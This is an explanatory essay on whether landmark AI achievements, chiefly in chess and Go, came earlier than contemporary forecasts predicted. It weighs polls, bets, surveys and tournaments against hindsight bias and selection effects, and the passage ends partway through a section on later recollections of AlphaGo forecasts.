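# Were landmark AI achievements surprising, judged by the forecasts made at the time?

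## How to check whether an achievement was surprising

Artificial intelligence (AI) has passed several famous milestones since the 1990s. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins much more accurately than earlier programs had. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

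People often say that experts had thought landmark AI achievements were decades away. Venki Ramakrishnan, then President of the Royal Society, wrote that AlphaFold 2 had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted", in a statement that DeepMind (2020) published with its results. Hassabis (2026), who led the company that built AlphaGo, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that its victory came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Grey and Segerie (2025) make a broader claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for a philanthropic foundation, had encountered the opposite view, that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI.

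The claim that AI has repeatedly beaten expert expectations by decades is true only if people who knew the field made forecasts before the events and put most of the probability on dates decades later than the actual ones. This must hold for most milestones, including obscure and disappointing ones. The claim fails if the forecasts cluster near the year the milestone was reached, if "decades" goes back to one person's remark, or if about as many milestones came late as came early.

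Whether an achievement was surprising depends on whose expectations are considered, when they held them, and how the event was worded. Someone who thought in 1997 that computers would need a century to master Go may have thought something quite different by 2015. Beating a European champion is also a different event from beating the best player in the world. The most important evidence is therefore a forecast made at the time, meaning a prediction in a document, poll, market or tournament that can be dated to before the event. Someone's later recollection of what they or others had expected is weaker evidence.

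### Kinds of forecast, from weak to strong

Forecasts made at the time also vary in quality. The weakest are offhand remarks, such as the guess of about ten years that the Go programmer Rémi Coulom gave a journalist in 2014. These remarks are somewhat useful because we know who made them and when. But the speaker loses nothing by being wrong and rarely gives a probability, so nobody can tell whether "ten years" meant "certainly not sooner" or "I don't know".

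A show of hands at a conference is a little better because it polls everyone in the room, including people journalists would not have contacted. But each person still gives only one answer, and somebody may have made up the question on the spot.

Surveys fix the wording of their questions and can ask for probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, who expected many of the milestones within ten years. Readers can now check those forecasts, a use the paper itself points out. However, survey answers can be unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the 2016 answers with those from a 2019 survey. The later respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, some of them much earlier. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates,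 moved 29.3 years closer. The date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved 24.7 years closer.

In 2019 the researchers asked when someone would achieve a milestone, whereas the earlier question was when it would become feasible. They acknowledge that this difference may have distorted the comparison, but the new wording should if anything have pushed the dates later, because nobody can achieve a milestone before it is feasible. Whatever the cause, a gap of "decades" between a forecast and an event can depend on which year's survey is used.

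Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured series, such as a rating or a test score, into the future. Anyone can redo the calculation from data that existed at the time, which makes it harder to fudge than an opinion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The weakness of extrapolation is that the forecast depends on which series is chosen. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, recalls Christian Szegedy arguing in 2020 that, because computers had passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. Listeners took it for a joke, since it had only two data points. The essay now calls the estimate conservative. The forecast has held up well so far, but it is weak evidence for the method because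 a line fits any two points perfectly.

Bets and prediction markets penalize people for being wrong. They also force the parties to agree on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the forecast event has happened. Without such rules, an old forecast may be impossible to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from forecasts made ten or more years ahead, partly because they were often too imprecise to check. Careful wording makes forecasts easier to check. Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned 111 AI questions in 2019, which ran on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Some looked more than six years ahead, and 69 of the 111 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

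The best evidence comes from scored tournaments, in which many people assign probabilities to many questions and the organisers score every forecast, including those on dull questions. The main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT). Its 169 participants were either superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) or domain experts (specialists in the field a question was about). When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Individual participants failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual performance by roughly one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer a group's forecast to that of a single member quoted by a reporter.

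This order concerns how firmly each kind of evidence pins down what people believed. A remark can turn out right and a tournament wrong.

### Why later recollections count for less

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to misremember how likely they had thought it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; journal version 1975), which studied predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972. Before each trip, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme.

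After the trip, between two weeks and several months after the first questionnaire, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to write down the probabilities they had originally given. Students who couldn't remember them were to give the ones they would have chosen on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as showing the bias if more of his or her answers had shifted towards the outcome than away from it.

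About three-quarters of the students showed the effect for events they believed had happened. The share was 84% after three to six months and 67% after only two weeks. For events they believed had not happened, it was 57%, not far from chance. The groups were small, roughly 120 students in all, and many who filled in the first questionnaire missed the second. Even so, the remembered forecasts clearly made the outcomes look less surprising than the original ones had. In the original forecasts, 10% of the events that students had called impossible went on to happen, by the students' own account. In the remembered forecasts, hardly any event with a probability under 30% had happened.

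Bernstein et al. (2016) credit this study and a companion experiment by Fischhoff with launching the scientific study of hindsight bias. The CIA (1999) summarised the work for its analysts, along with related experiments in which people read about an obscure historical conflict and judged how likely each possible ending had been. Telling readers that one of four endings had occurred roughly doubled the probability they thought it had deserved beforehand. Warning them about the bias did not help, and neither did asking them how other people who didn't know the outcome would have judged. This last result matters for AI because the usual claim is about what other people thought, such as "many experts" or "many people in the field".

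The CIA's summary, though careful, contains a small error. It describes the bias as growing with time both for events that happened and for events that did not. Fischhoff and Beyth found that it shrank for events that had not happened, with 64% of students showing it after two weeks and 51% after some months.

Hindsight bias usually makes people understate how surprised they were, but after very unexpected events it may reverse, so that people recall having expected the outcome less than they did. Mazursky and Ofir (1990) reported this reversal in *I could never have expected it to happen*, and Ofir and Mazursky's later *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* argued that strong surprise can remove or reverse the bias. Critics objected that the 1990 experiments had people rate the quality of products, not the likelihood of an event. Because the question is disputed,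 we can't assume that a recollection such as "I thought this was decades away" deserves extra trust for running against the usual bias, and we can't correct it by a standard amount. A written forecast avoids the problem, which is why the blog Planned Obsolescence, having concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 did surprise most experts, urged them to register their forecasts for 2024 and 2025 in advance.

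### Medians, ranges and bits

A good forecast of a date spreads probability over many years. Suppose that in January 2020 a forecaster, Anna, estimates when a program will first beat the world champion at a board game. Only a win in a public match of at least five games at tournament speed counts. Anna gives a 5% chance to a win before 2023, 25% before 2028, 50% before 2035 and 95% before 2070.

Her median forecast is 2035, so she thinks the win is equally likely to come before or after the start of that year. Her 90% credible interval, the range she believes has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, runs from 2023 to 2070. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. For her median, the horizon is fifteen years.

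Now the program wins at the end of 2027, seven years before Anna's median. By her forecast this isn't very surprising, because she gave a one in four chance of a win by then, and the date is well inside her interval. If her forecasts are sound, half of the events she forecasts will happen before her medians, some of them long before. The win is much more surprising by her colleague Ben's forecast. It came little more than a year before his median of 2029, but he gave only a 2% chance of a win before 2028.

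Years ahead of the median are therefore a poor measure of surprise. A better one is surprisal, which depends on the probability *p* that the forecaster gave beforehand to what happened:

surprisal = log₂(1/*p*) bits

An outcome with a probability of 50% carries log₂(2) = 1 bit, as much as a coin landing heads. Each further bit halves the probability. Anna's surprisal is log₂(4) = 2 bits and Ben's is log₂(50), or about 5.6. For the olympiad gold medal of 2025, to which the XPT's domain experts had given 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%, the sums are:

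| Probability given beforehand | 1/*p* | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 bit |
| 8.6% | 11.6 | about 3.5 bits |
| 2.3% | 43.5 | about 5.4 bits |

The result was a real surprise by the superforecasters' figure, which makes it less likely than five heads in a row but more likely than six. One such result doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong, because someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Many such results on unrelated questions would be stronger evidence of poor forecasting, because the surprisals of independent events add up.

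Memory can make an event seem much less surprising than it was. For events that Fischhoff and Beyth's students believed had happened, the line through the typical answers shows that an original forecast of 10% was remembered as 58%. On the same scale, that reduces the surprise from 3.3 bits to 0.8. Some of the points behind the line come from five or fewer judgments.

### The selection problem

Achievements become landmarks partly because they surprised people, so a list of landmarks makes forecasters look wrong more often than they are. If a perfectly calibrated group forecasts dates for 100 milestones, with a 90% credible interval for each, about five milestones will come earlier than their intervals allow and about five later. The early ones make headlines, but the late ones go unnoticed because nothing happens when they were expected, so a list of famous cases will make even this group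 seem to underestimate progress. The XPT forecasters who underestimated AI at the olympiad also made a less discussed error in the other direction, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60, while the actual figure was 0.01.

One remedy is to look at milestones that people named in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this point about the Riemann hypothesis. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. He argued that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. The other remedy is to count whole lists of forecasts,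 including the late and forgotten items.

Selection also affects which old forecasts people quote. After a success, writers have a strong incentive to quote the most pessimistic forecast they can find.

### Four questions

You can avoid most of these errors by asking exactly what was forecast, who made the forecast and when, and how it compares with what people said afterwards.

When AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, Smithsonian magazine announced that the moment had arrived "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". The schedule came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan, who told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, and maybe longer. He named no opponent and gave no probability. The news of Fan Hui's defeat came nineteen years later, in January 2016, so even if Hut's remark is read literally,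 AlphaGo was about 81 years early. The magazine's figure counts the hundred years from 2016 instead of 1997.

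## Chess: a champion beaten close to the date some had predicted

Computer chess specialists spent about forty years forecasting the defeat of the world champion, and many of their dated forecasts survive. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s had expected much faster progress than occurred, but by the 1980s the usual guess was around 2000. Chess is therefore a useful comparison for later milestones that people describe as decades early.

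### The early optimists

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published a famous forecast in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958, and the web page *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the wording. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The deadline for the chess forecast passed in 1968, 29 years before Deep Blue's win.

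Researchers had recently found a way for a program to skip moves it had already refuted, which seemed to make chess much easier. But the method works well only if the program looks at the strongest moves first, and getting programs to do that turned out to be hard.

Simon's forecast has changed in the retelling. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat a grandmaster within ten years, and later noted that he had been wrong by a factor of four. But beating a grandmaster is easier than beating the world champion, and the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. If the forecast was about beating a grandmaster, Simon was wrong by a factor of about three.

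In August 1968, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", lost a friendly game to the Scottish chess champion, David Levy. McCarthy told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy describes what followed in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was earning £895 a year and offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, immediately asked for half the bet. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who first proposed a limit of five years, and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later joined for £250 each. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250.

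Levy won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, 3½ to 1½ in Toronto in 1978. Programs of the time could find short tactical tricks but not long plans, so Levy made quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He lost only the fourth game, in which he deliberately tried a risky opening. In a February 1979 letter, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, he reported that three of his opponents had paid promptly and that Kozdrowicki had not.

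McCarthy told Levy that he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet, but the progress had come from "brute force" programs, which examine huge numbers of positions and use little knowledge of chess.

Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next five years, and won that too, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then stopped betting, because he could see programs making serious progress, and offered a prize instead. Deep Thought won it in 1989, 21 years after McCarthy had bet that a program would beat Levy within ten. It beat him by four games to nil, the score Levy says he had predicted.

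Levy had made the opposite mistake about the world championship. The Afflictor blog post *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him as saying in about 1973 that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. By 1979 he was sure there would be one.

### Forecasts from the 1980s

In 2012, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who helped create the chess machine Belle, recalled a world computer chess championship around 1980 where participants predicted when a program would beat the world champion. He said that everyone else was far too optimistic and that his own answer was 2011.

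This recollection dates from more than thirty years after the event, but it can be compared with forecasts that people gave at a North American championship in about 1982. Thompson said more than twenty years, which fits his story. Monty Newborn, a tournament organiser, said five years, and Michael Valvo, the tournament director, said ten, and both were indeed too optimistic. But Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the program Sargon, said fifteen, which was almost exactly right. Others said it would never happen, and the most common answer was around 2000. Thompson may have had another championship in mind, but his rivals were not all optimists, and his own forecast of 2011 was fourteen years too late.

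The best-known forecast of the decade is in Levy (1986), *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, published in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. In early 2016, Levy wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that the article had named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning world champion. If Levy remembered correctly, he predicted the right year eleven years in advance.

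An earlier account gives a different year. In March 1993 Jay Whitley summarised a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn in an internet newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). Whitley reported that Levy had extrapolated the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985, and that the line reached world champion level in 1994. The article may have contained both years, one for reaching the rating and one for winning a match. But the evidence for 1994, which was only three years too early, is better because Whitley wrote it down four years before the outcome was known.

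Whitley also reported a poll from the same book, in which 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. The mean answer was 2005, excluding those who said "never", and Whitley estimated the median at 2000. The median is the better guide to the typical answer because a few very late dates can raise the mean. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was working on Deep Thought and later worked on Deep Blue, said 1994.

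Levy answered 2014. Three years earlier, his own graph had shown computers reaching champion level in 1994. In his 2016 article, he calls most of his public predictions "spot on" and admits a bad miss on Go, but he doesn't mention the 2014 answer. Someone who read only that article would think he had trusted the trend all along.

Chess players could be more sceptical than programmers. Scientific American (1990) reports that when Kasparov was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way". Ten months later, the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to Deep Thought. In a 1989 interview, translated from French in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!" He had some reason for confidence, since he beat Deep Thought decisively in both games of a short match that year. But the Los Angeles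 Times (1989) estimated that all but the hundred or so strongest players in the world would now lose to the best machines. A few months later, the home-computing magazine Compute! (1990) published a forecast by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be world champion within four years.

Experts' forecasts didn't always get more accurate as the date approached. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, had said 2000 in the Edmonton poll, but in the 1993 discussion he moved his forecast to the decade 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years working on how a program should evaluate an isolated passed pawn (a pawn with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way). Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and the program couldn't distinguish the two cases. Hyatt was right about the difficulty, but Deep Blue won four years later. Steven Edwards,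 another participant, had expected a computer champion too early. He had won $50 by betting in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and had then bet his winnings that a computer would be world champion by the end of 1995. Deep Blue won sixteen months after that deadline.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date given | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | by 1968 | 29 years too soon |
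| about 1982 | commonest opinion at a tournament | about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| 1986 | Levy's extrapolation, as Whitley reported it | 1994 | 3 years too soon |
| 1989 | Edmonton poll, median | about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| 1989 | Levy, in the same poll | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| 1990 | Adams | by 1994 | 3 years too soon |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The Edmonton poll is the best single measure of what specialists expected. Deep Blue won about three years before the poll's median date, which was eleven years away when the poll was taken, so the win was not very surprising by that standard. The respondents gave single dates rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate the surprisal in bits.

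### Why ratings made dates possible

Chess players have ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which go up when they do better than expected against rated opponents and down when they do worse. What matters is the difference between two ratings. If a player leads by *d* points, the formula for the score he or she should expect per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each expect to score half a point per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should expect 0.76, or about three wins in four games if there are no draws, and a player rated 400 points higher should expect 0.91. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007) puts the median American tournament player at about 1200, while Kasparov reached 2851.

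Forecasters could extrapolate from chess ratings. Over the forty years before Deep Blue's win, the best programs gained roughly 40 points a year and the best humans about 2, so the gap closed by about 38 points a year. At that rate, a program 380 points behind the champion should catch up in ten years. If the gap were actually 100 points wider, it would take less than three years longer, so even rough data allowed a useful forecast.

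The data were rough. For example, Levy said in his interview with the Computer History Museum that the American and international rating scales differed by about 150 points. Anyone who compared a program's American rating with Kasparov's international one would therefore have predicted a date about four years too early.

Progress was steady largely because computers kept getting faster. A faster machine can look further ahead, so programs improved even without added chess knowledge. The Spracklens attributed 90% of the improvement they saw to speed. Robinson (1995) estimated that above a rating of 2500, each doubling of speed added about 40 points.

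Progress was also regular in later data. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The group took the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and measured sudden jumps in years of ordinary progress. It found no jump of ten years or more. The largest it singled out was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association began using faster computers at about the same time as it added a much stronger program, Rybka 3.

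AI Impacts copied the figures in this series from Wikipedia without checking them and assumed the trend was a straight line. The series also leaves out specialised machines such as Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chess chips. So although it supports the claim that chess programs improved steadily, it can't show whether Deep Blue itself was ahead of the trend.

### What a rating could not say about one match

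A trend in ratings can suggest when a program will be about as strong as the champion, but it can't predict who will win a six-game match. If two players are equally strong and half their games are draws, each has about a 39% chance of winning the match, and there is about a 23% chance of a tie. A player rated 50 points lower still wins about one match in five, and a player rated 100 points lower wins about one in twelve.

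The 1997 match was close. Kasparov won the first game. In the second, the computer declined a pawn that he had expected it to take, and he resigned, believing he was lost. The next day, people following the match online showed that he could have drawn. According to Hoekenga, his confidence never recovered. Three draws followed, and in the sixth game he played an unfamiliar opening, made a mistake on the seventh move and resigned after nineteen. If he had drawn the second game and the others had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3 and the milestone would have come later.

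Ratings were also an imperfect guide because a player who did well against one group of opponents would not necessarily do as well against another, and computers and humans had very different strengths. Robinson estimated that a very fast machine would have a rating near 3000, but added that nobody knew how it would do against the best grandmasters, who might defeat it through deep positional play. Levy had exploited the same weakness with quiet moves in 1978.

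After the match, Levy's *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (1997) compared the old predictions with extrapolations from the number of positions programs examined per second and from their yearly gain in strength. Levy concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but not that it was the strongest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best program's rating on the Swedish rating list did not pass the best human's until 2006.

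The year in which computers overtook the champion depends on the criterion used. Deep Blue first won a single game against Kasparov at tournament speed in February 1996, in a match that it lost 4–2. It won a match in 1997, and computers' ratings passed the champion's in 2006. Participants in the 1993 discussion noticed the ambiguity and began giving separate dates for a game and a match. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game, which was right, and 2020 for a match. Paul Rubin also said 1996 for a game, but "never" for a match, because he couldn't see why a champion who had already lost a game to a machine would agree to play one.

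## Go: what was predicted before AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in London in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when it also announced a match against Lee Sedol, whom it described as the top player of the past decade. AlphaGo won that match 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

There are fewer dated forecasts about Go than about chess. The most accurate came from an engineer who expected a very different kind of program to win. One programmer's reluctant guess was the most influential, and people later repeated it as the general view of experts.

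### Forecasts from 1997

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so four moves can lead to 1.6 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. It is also hard for a program to tell who is ahead, because a single stone can decide whether a large group survives.

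Piet Hut's guess of a hundred years appeared in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), two months after Deep Blue's victory. Hut had some reason for pessimism because, as he pointed out, a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. The article also quoted five people who worked on computer Go or computer chess, but none of them gave a date. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, criticized a particular method, calling brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

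The reporter joked that programmers wanted "another century or two" to win a $1.4 million prize from Taiwan's Ing Foundation, and described the prize as a reward for beating a human champion. According to computer-go.info, a website on computer Go events, the top prize actually required a program to beat trainee professionals on equal terms. Even so, programs only ever won the prizes for games in which they received eleven or more handicap stones, which are free stones given to the weaker player at the start.

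Three weeks after Hut's remark, Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, were giving about a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017, so the prediction came true on any reasonable reading, with a surprisal of only about 0.7 bits. Finney gave the odds for a single day, and nobody knows how much the players knew about Go. But their forecast, unlike Hut's, had a probability and a deadline. A journalist looking in 2016 for forecasts from 1997 could have found this one, with a median before 2020, as well as Hut's guess near 2097.

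Darren Cook, a software developer, also surveyed Go programmers and others in 1997. He asked when a program would reach 1-dan, the rank of a strong amateur. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he also asked when one would beat world champions. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher ranked just below 1-dan, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

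Tromp won the bet in December 2010 by beating the program Many Faces of Go four games to nil. In a forum poll, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 Go players had expected Tromp to win and 7 had expected the computer to. But the result made programs look weaker than they were. Tromp had improved to 2-dan since making the bet, and the author of Zen, probably the strongest program, had kept it out of the match. Zen beat Tromp three games to one in January 2012. Tromp's forecast was right by about a year, and might have been wrong if Cook had been able to use Zen.

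### Right about the date, wrong about the method

From 2006, Go programs improved quickly thanks to a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program evaluates a position by playing many games from it to the end, using largely random moves, and counting how often each side wins. In an example from Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on the Go program Fuego, one move leads to a win in 73% of the random games and another in 54%. The program then explores the promising moves more deeply.

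Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, thought the future lay elsewhere. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", using the brute-force approach that had worked in chess. His argument went as follows:

1. A Go player has about 200 choices per turn, but a program can safely ignore most of them. Alpha-beta pruning, the old chess method of skipping refuted moves, reduces the effective number of choices to about its square root. A second technique, null-move pruning, reduces it to about the square root of that. This leaves about 3.8 choices per turn in Go, fewer than the 6.2 that remain in chess with alpha-beta pruning alone.
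2. Judging the final positions is harder, because the program must work out which groups of stones will survive. Each group might require a search of between a thousand and a million further positions. But most fights involve only a small part of the board, so the program can store the answers and reuse them.
3. Faster hardware would pay for the rest. Hsu expected a hundredfold gain from putting a better Deep Blue on one chip, another hundredfold from combining 480 such chips, and another from ten more years of progress. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

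AlphaGo beat Lee nineteen months before Hsu's deadline, but by searching less. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It chose them with neural networks trained on human games and self-play to identify promising moves and predict the winner. It also used Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had said "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans. A blogger who replied to Hsu in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* had rightly thought Monte Carlo methods were obviously the most promising direction.

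Hsu's success is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood how the problem would be solved. But his forecast shows that a leading expert on game-playing machines publicly expected a champion Go machine by 2017, though he wrote only that he "certainly wouldn't bet against it".

### What specialists wrote from 2012 to 2014

A 2012 book on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, discussed Go in a chapter on the future of the field. It concluded that such methods "can hardly be employed well for playing such games", because learning to judge a position accurately was too difficult. AlphaGo learned to do this within four years. However, the passage described the methods of the time and gave no date. It also listed a method that could learn to evaluate positions both accurately and quickly as an interesting goal for research.

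The forecast that mattered most later came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and invented Monte Carlo tree search. In March 2014, Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda in Tokyo after starting with four handicap stones. Alan Levinovitz, covering the event for Wired, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes his reply: "I think maybe ten years." Coulom added that he did not like to make predictions.

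Coulom's answer was not especially pessimistic for its time. Levinovitz commented that ten years might prove too optimistic. He reported that many Go players doubted whether computers would ever beat the best humans, while programmers almost unanimously believed they would. Among readers of the blog, one predicted "never" and another thought ten more years "should do the trick". A third asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind later did to train AlphaGo, but did not expect the combination to match the best programs.

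Two months after the Wired article, Schaeffer and colleagues, who were among the best-informed people in the world on this question, wrote that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but gave no date. They rated the best programs as strong amateurs and noted that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

The table compares the dated forecasts with AlphaGo's victory over Lee in March 2016.

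| Date | Forecaster | Expertise | Wording | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Piet Hut | astrophysicist and Go fan | "may be a hundred years", perhaps longer | at least 81 years too late |
| August 1997 | Foresight Exchange players | unknown | about 60% before 2020 | happened in time (0.7 bits) |
| October 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | designer of chess machines | "can be built within 10 years" | correct |
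| 2012 | book on reinforcement learning | machine learning | "can hardly be employed well" | no date, but wrong about the method's prospects |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | leading Go programmer | "I think maybe ten years" | about 8 years too late |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | game programmers | "eventually" | no date |

Only Hut's forecast was wrong by decades, and he was the only named forecaster who did not work on game-playing computers. Coulom's error of eight years is large for a ten-year forecast. But he gave no probability, so "maybe ten years" may have left plenty of room for an earlier date.

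### The show of hands in June 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and 33 winners of its Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel discussion, the moderator asked the audience to predict by a show of hands when computers would master Go. The video of the panel supports a much weaker claim than the one people have since cited the episode for, which is that none of 33 Turing Award winners foresaw a computer victory within ten years.

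Ken Thompson answered the question first, by recalling the chess forecasts made around 1980, when others had been too optimistic and he had said 2011. The audience therefore voted just after a famous computer scientist had warned them against optimism and given a very late date as an example.

The moderator started at 90 years and went down in steps of ten. He seems to have meant "within 90 years", then "within 80 years" and so on. In that case, someone who expected a computer to win in 25 years should have kept a hand up from 90 to 30 and lowered it at 20. But new hands went up at 50, so some people probably thought he meant "about 50 years from now". A reasonable number of hands were up at ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, one man responded, and the audience laughed.

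This ambiguity makes the vote impossible to score. AlphaGo beat Lee less than four years later, so those who meant "within ten years" were right, while those who meant "about ten years from now" were about six years too late. Someone who expected a win in eight years might have raised a hand at ten and then lowered it, assuming "less than ten" meant much sooner.

The figure of 33 is even less reliable, because it counts the winners scheduled to attend the celebration. They were only part of the audience, many people never raised a hand, and the video doesn't show how each winner voted. The winners there included cryptographers and internet pioneers, who had no special knowledge of Go. The man who said "less than ten years" did so partly because of progress in analysing facial expressions, which had nothing to do with how AlphaGo won.

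The vote suggests that many computer scientists in the room expected Go to take decades. Yet coverage in the ACM's own magazine, Communications of the ACM, was more optimistic. *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012), published there that year, said that programs were "beginning to challenge top professional players". Another article in the magazine, from about the same time, described Go as a stronghold of human superiority but added that this "may be about to change". People who followed computer Go had good reason to expect faster progress than the audience did.

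### What people remembered afterwards

Many more people described their expectations after DeepMind announced its victory over Fan Hui. David Levy, who had won his bets on chess, wrote in HuffPost UK in February 2016 that he had been telling "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach world champion level in about 2035, which was nineteen years too late. He also recalled predicting, correctly, that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. A month before AlphaGo played Lee, when no program had yet beaten a world champion, he conceded that he had been wrong about 2035.

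Others remembered expecting a shorter wait. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan, told Nature in an interview reprinted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go players had thought a program would take "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said five to ten years in Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. In Conn (2016), *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi said her field "did not expect this to happen so soon". Another researcher, Victoria Krakovna, said many experts had not expected it in the next decade.

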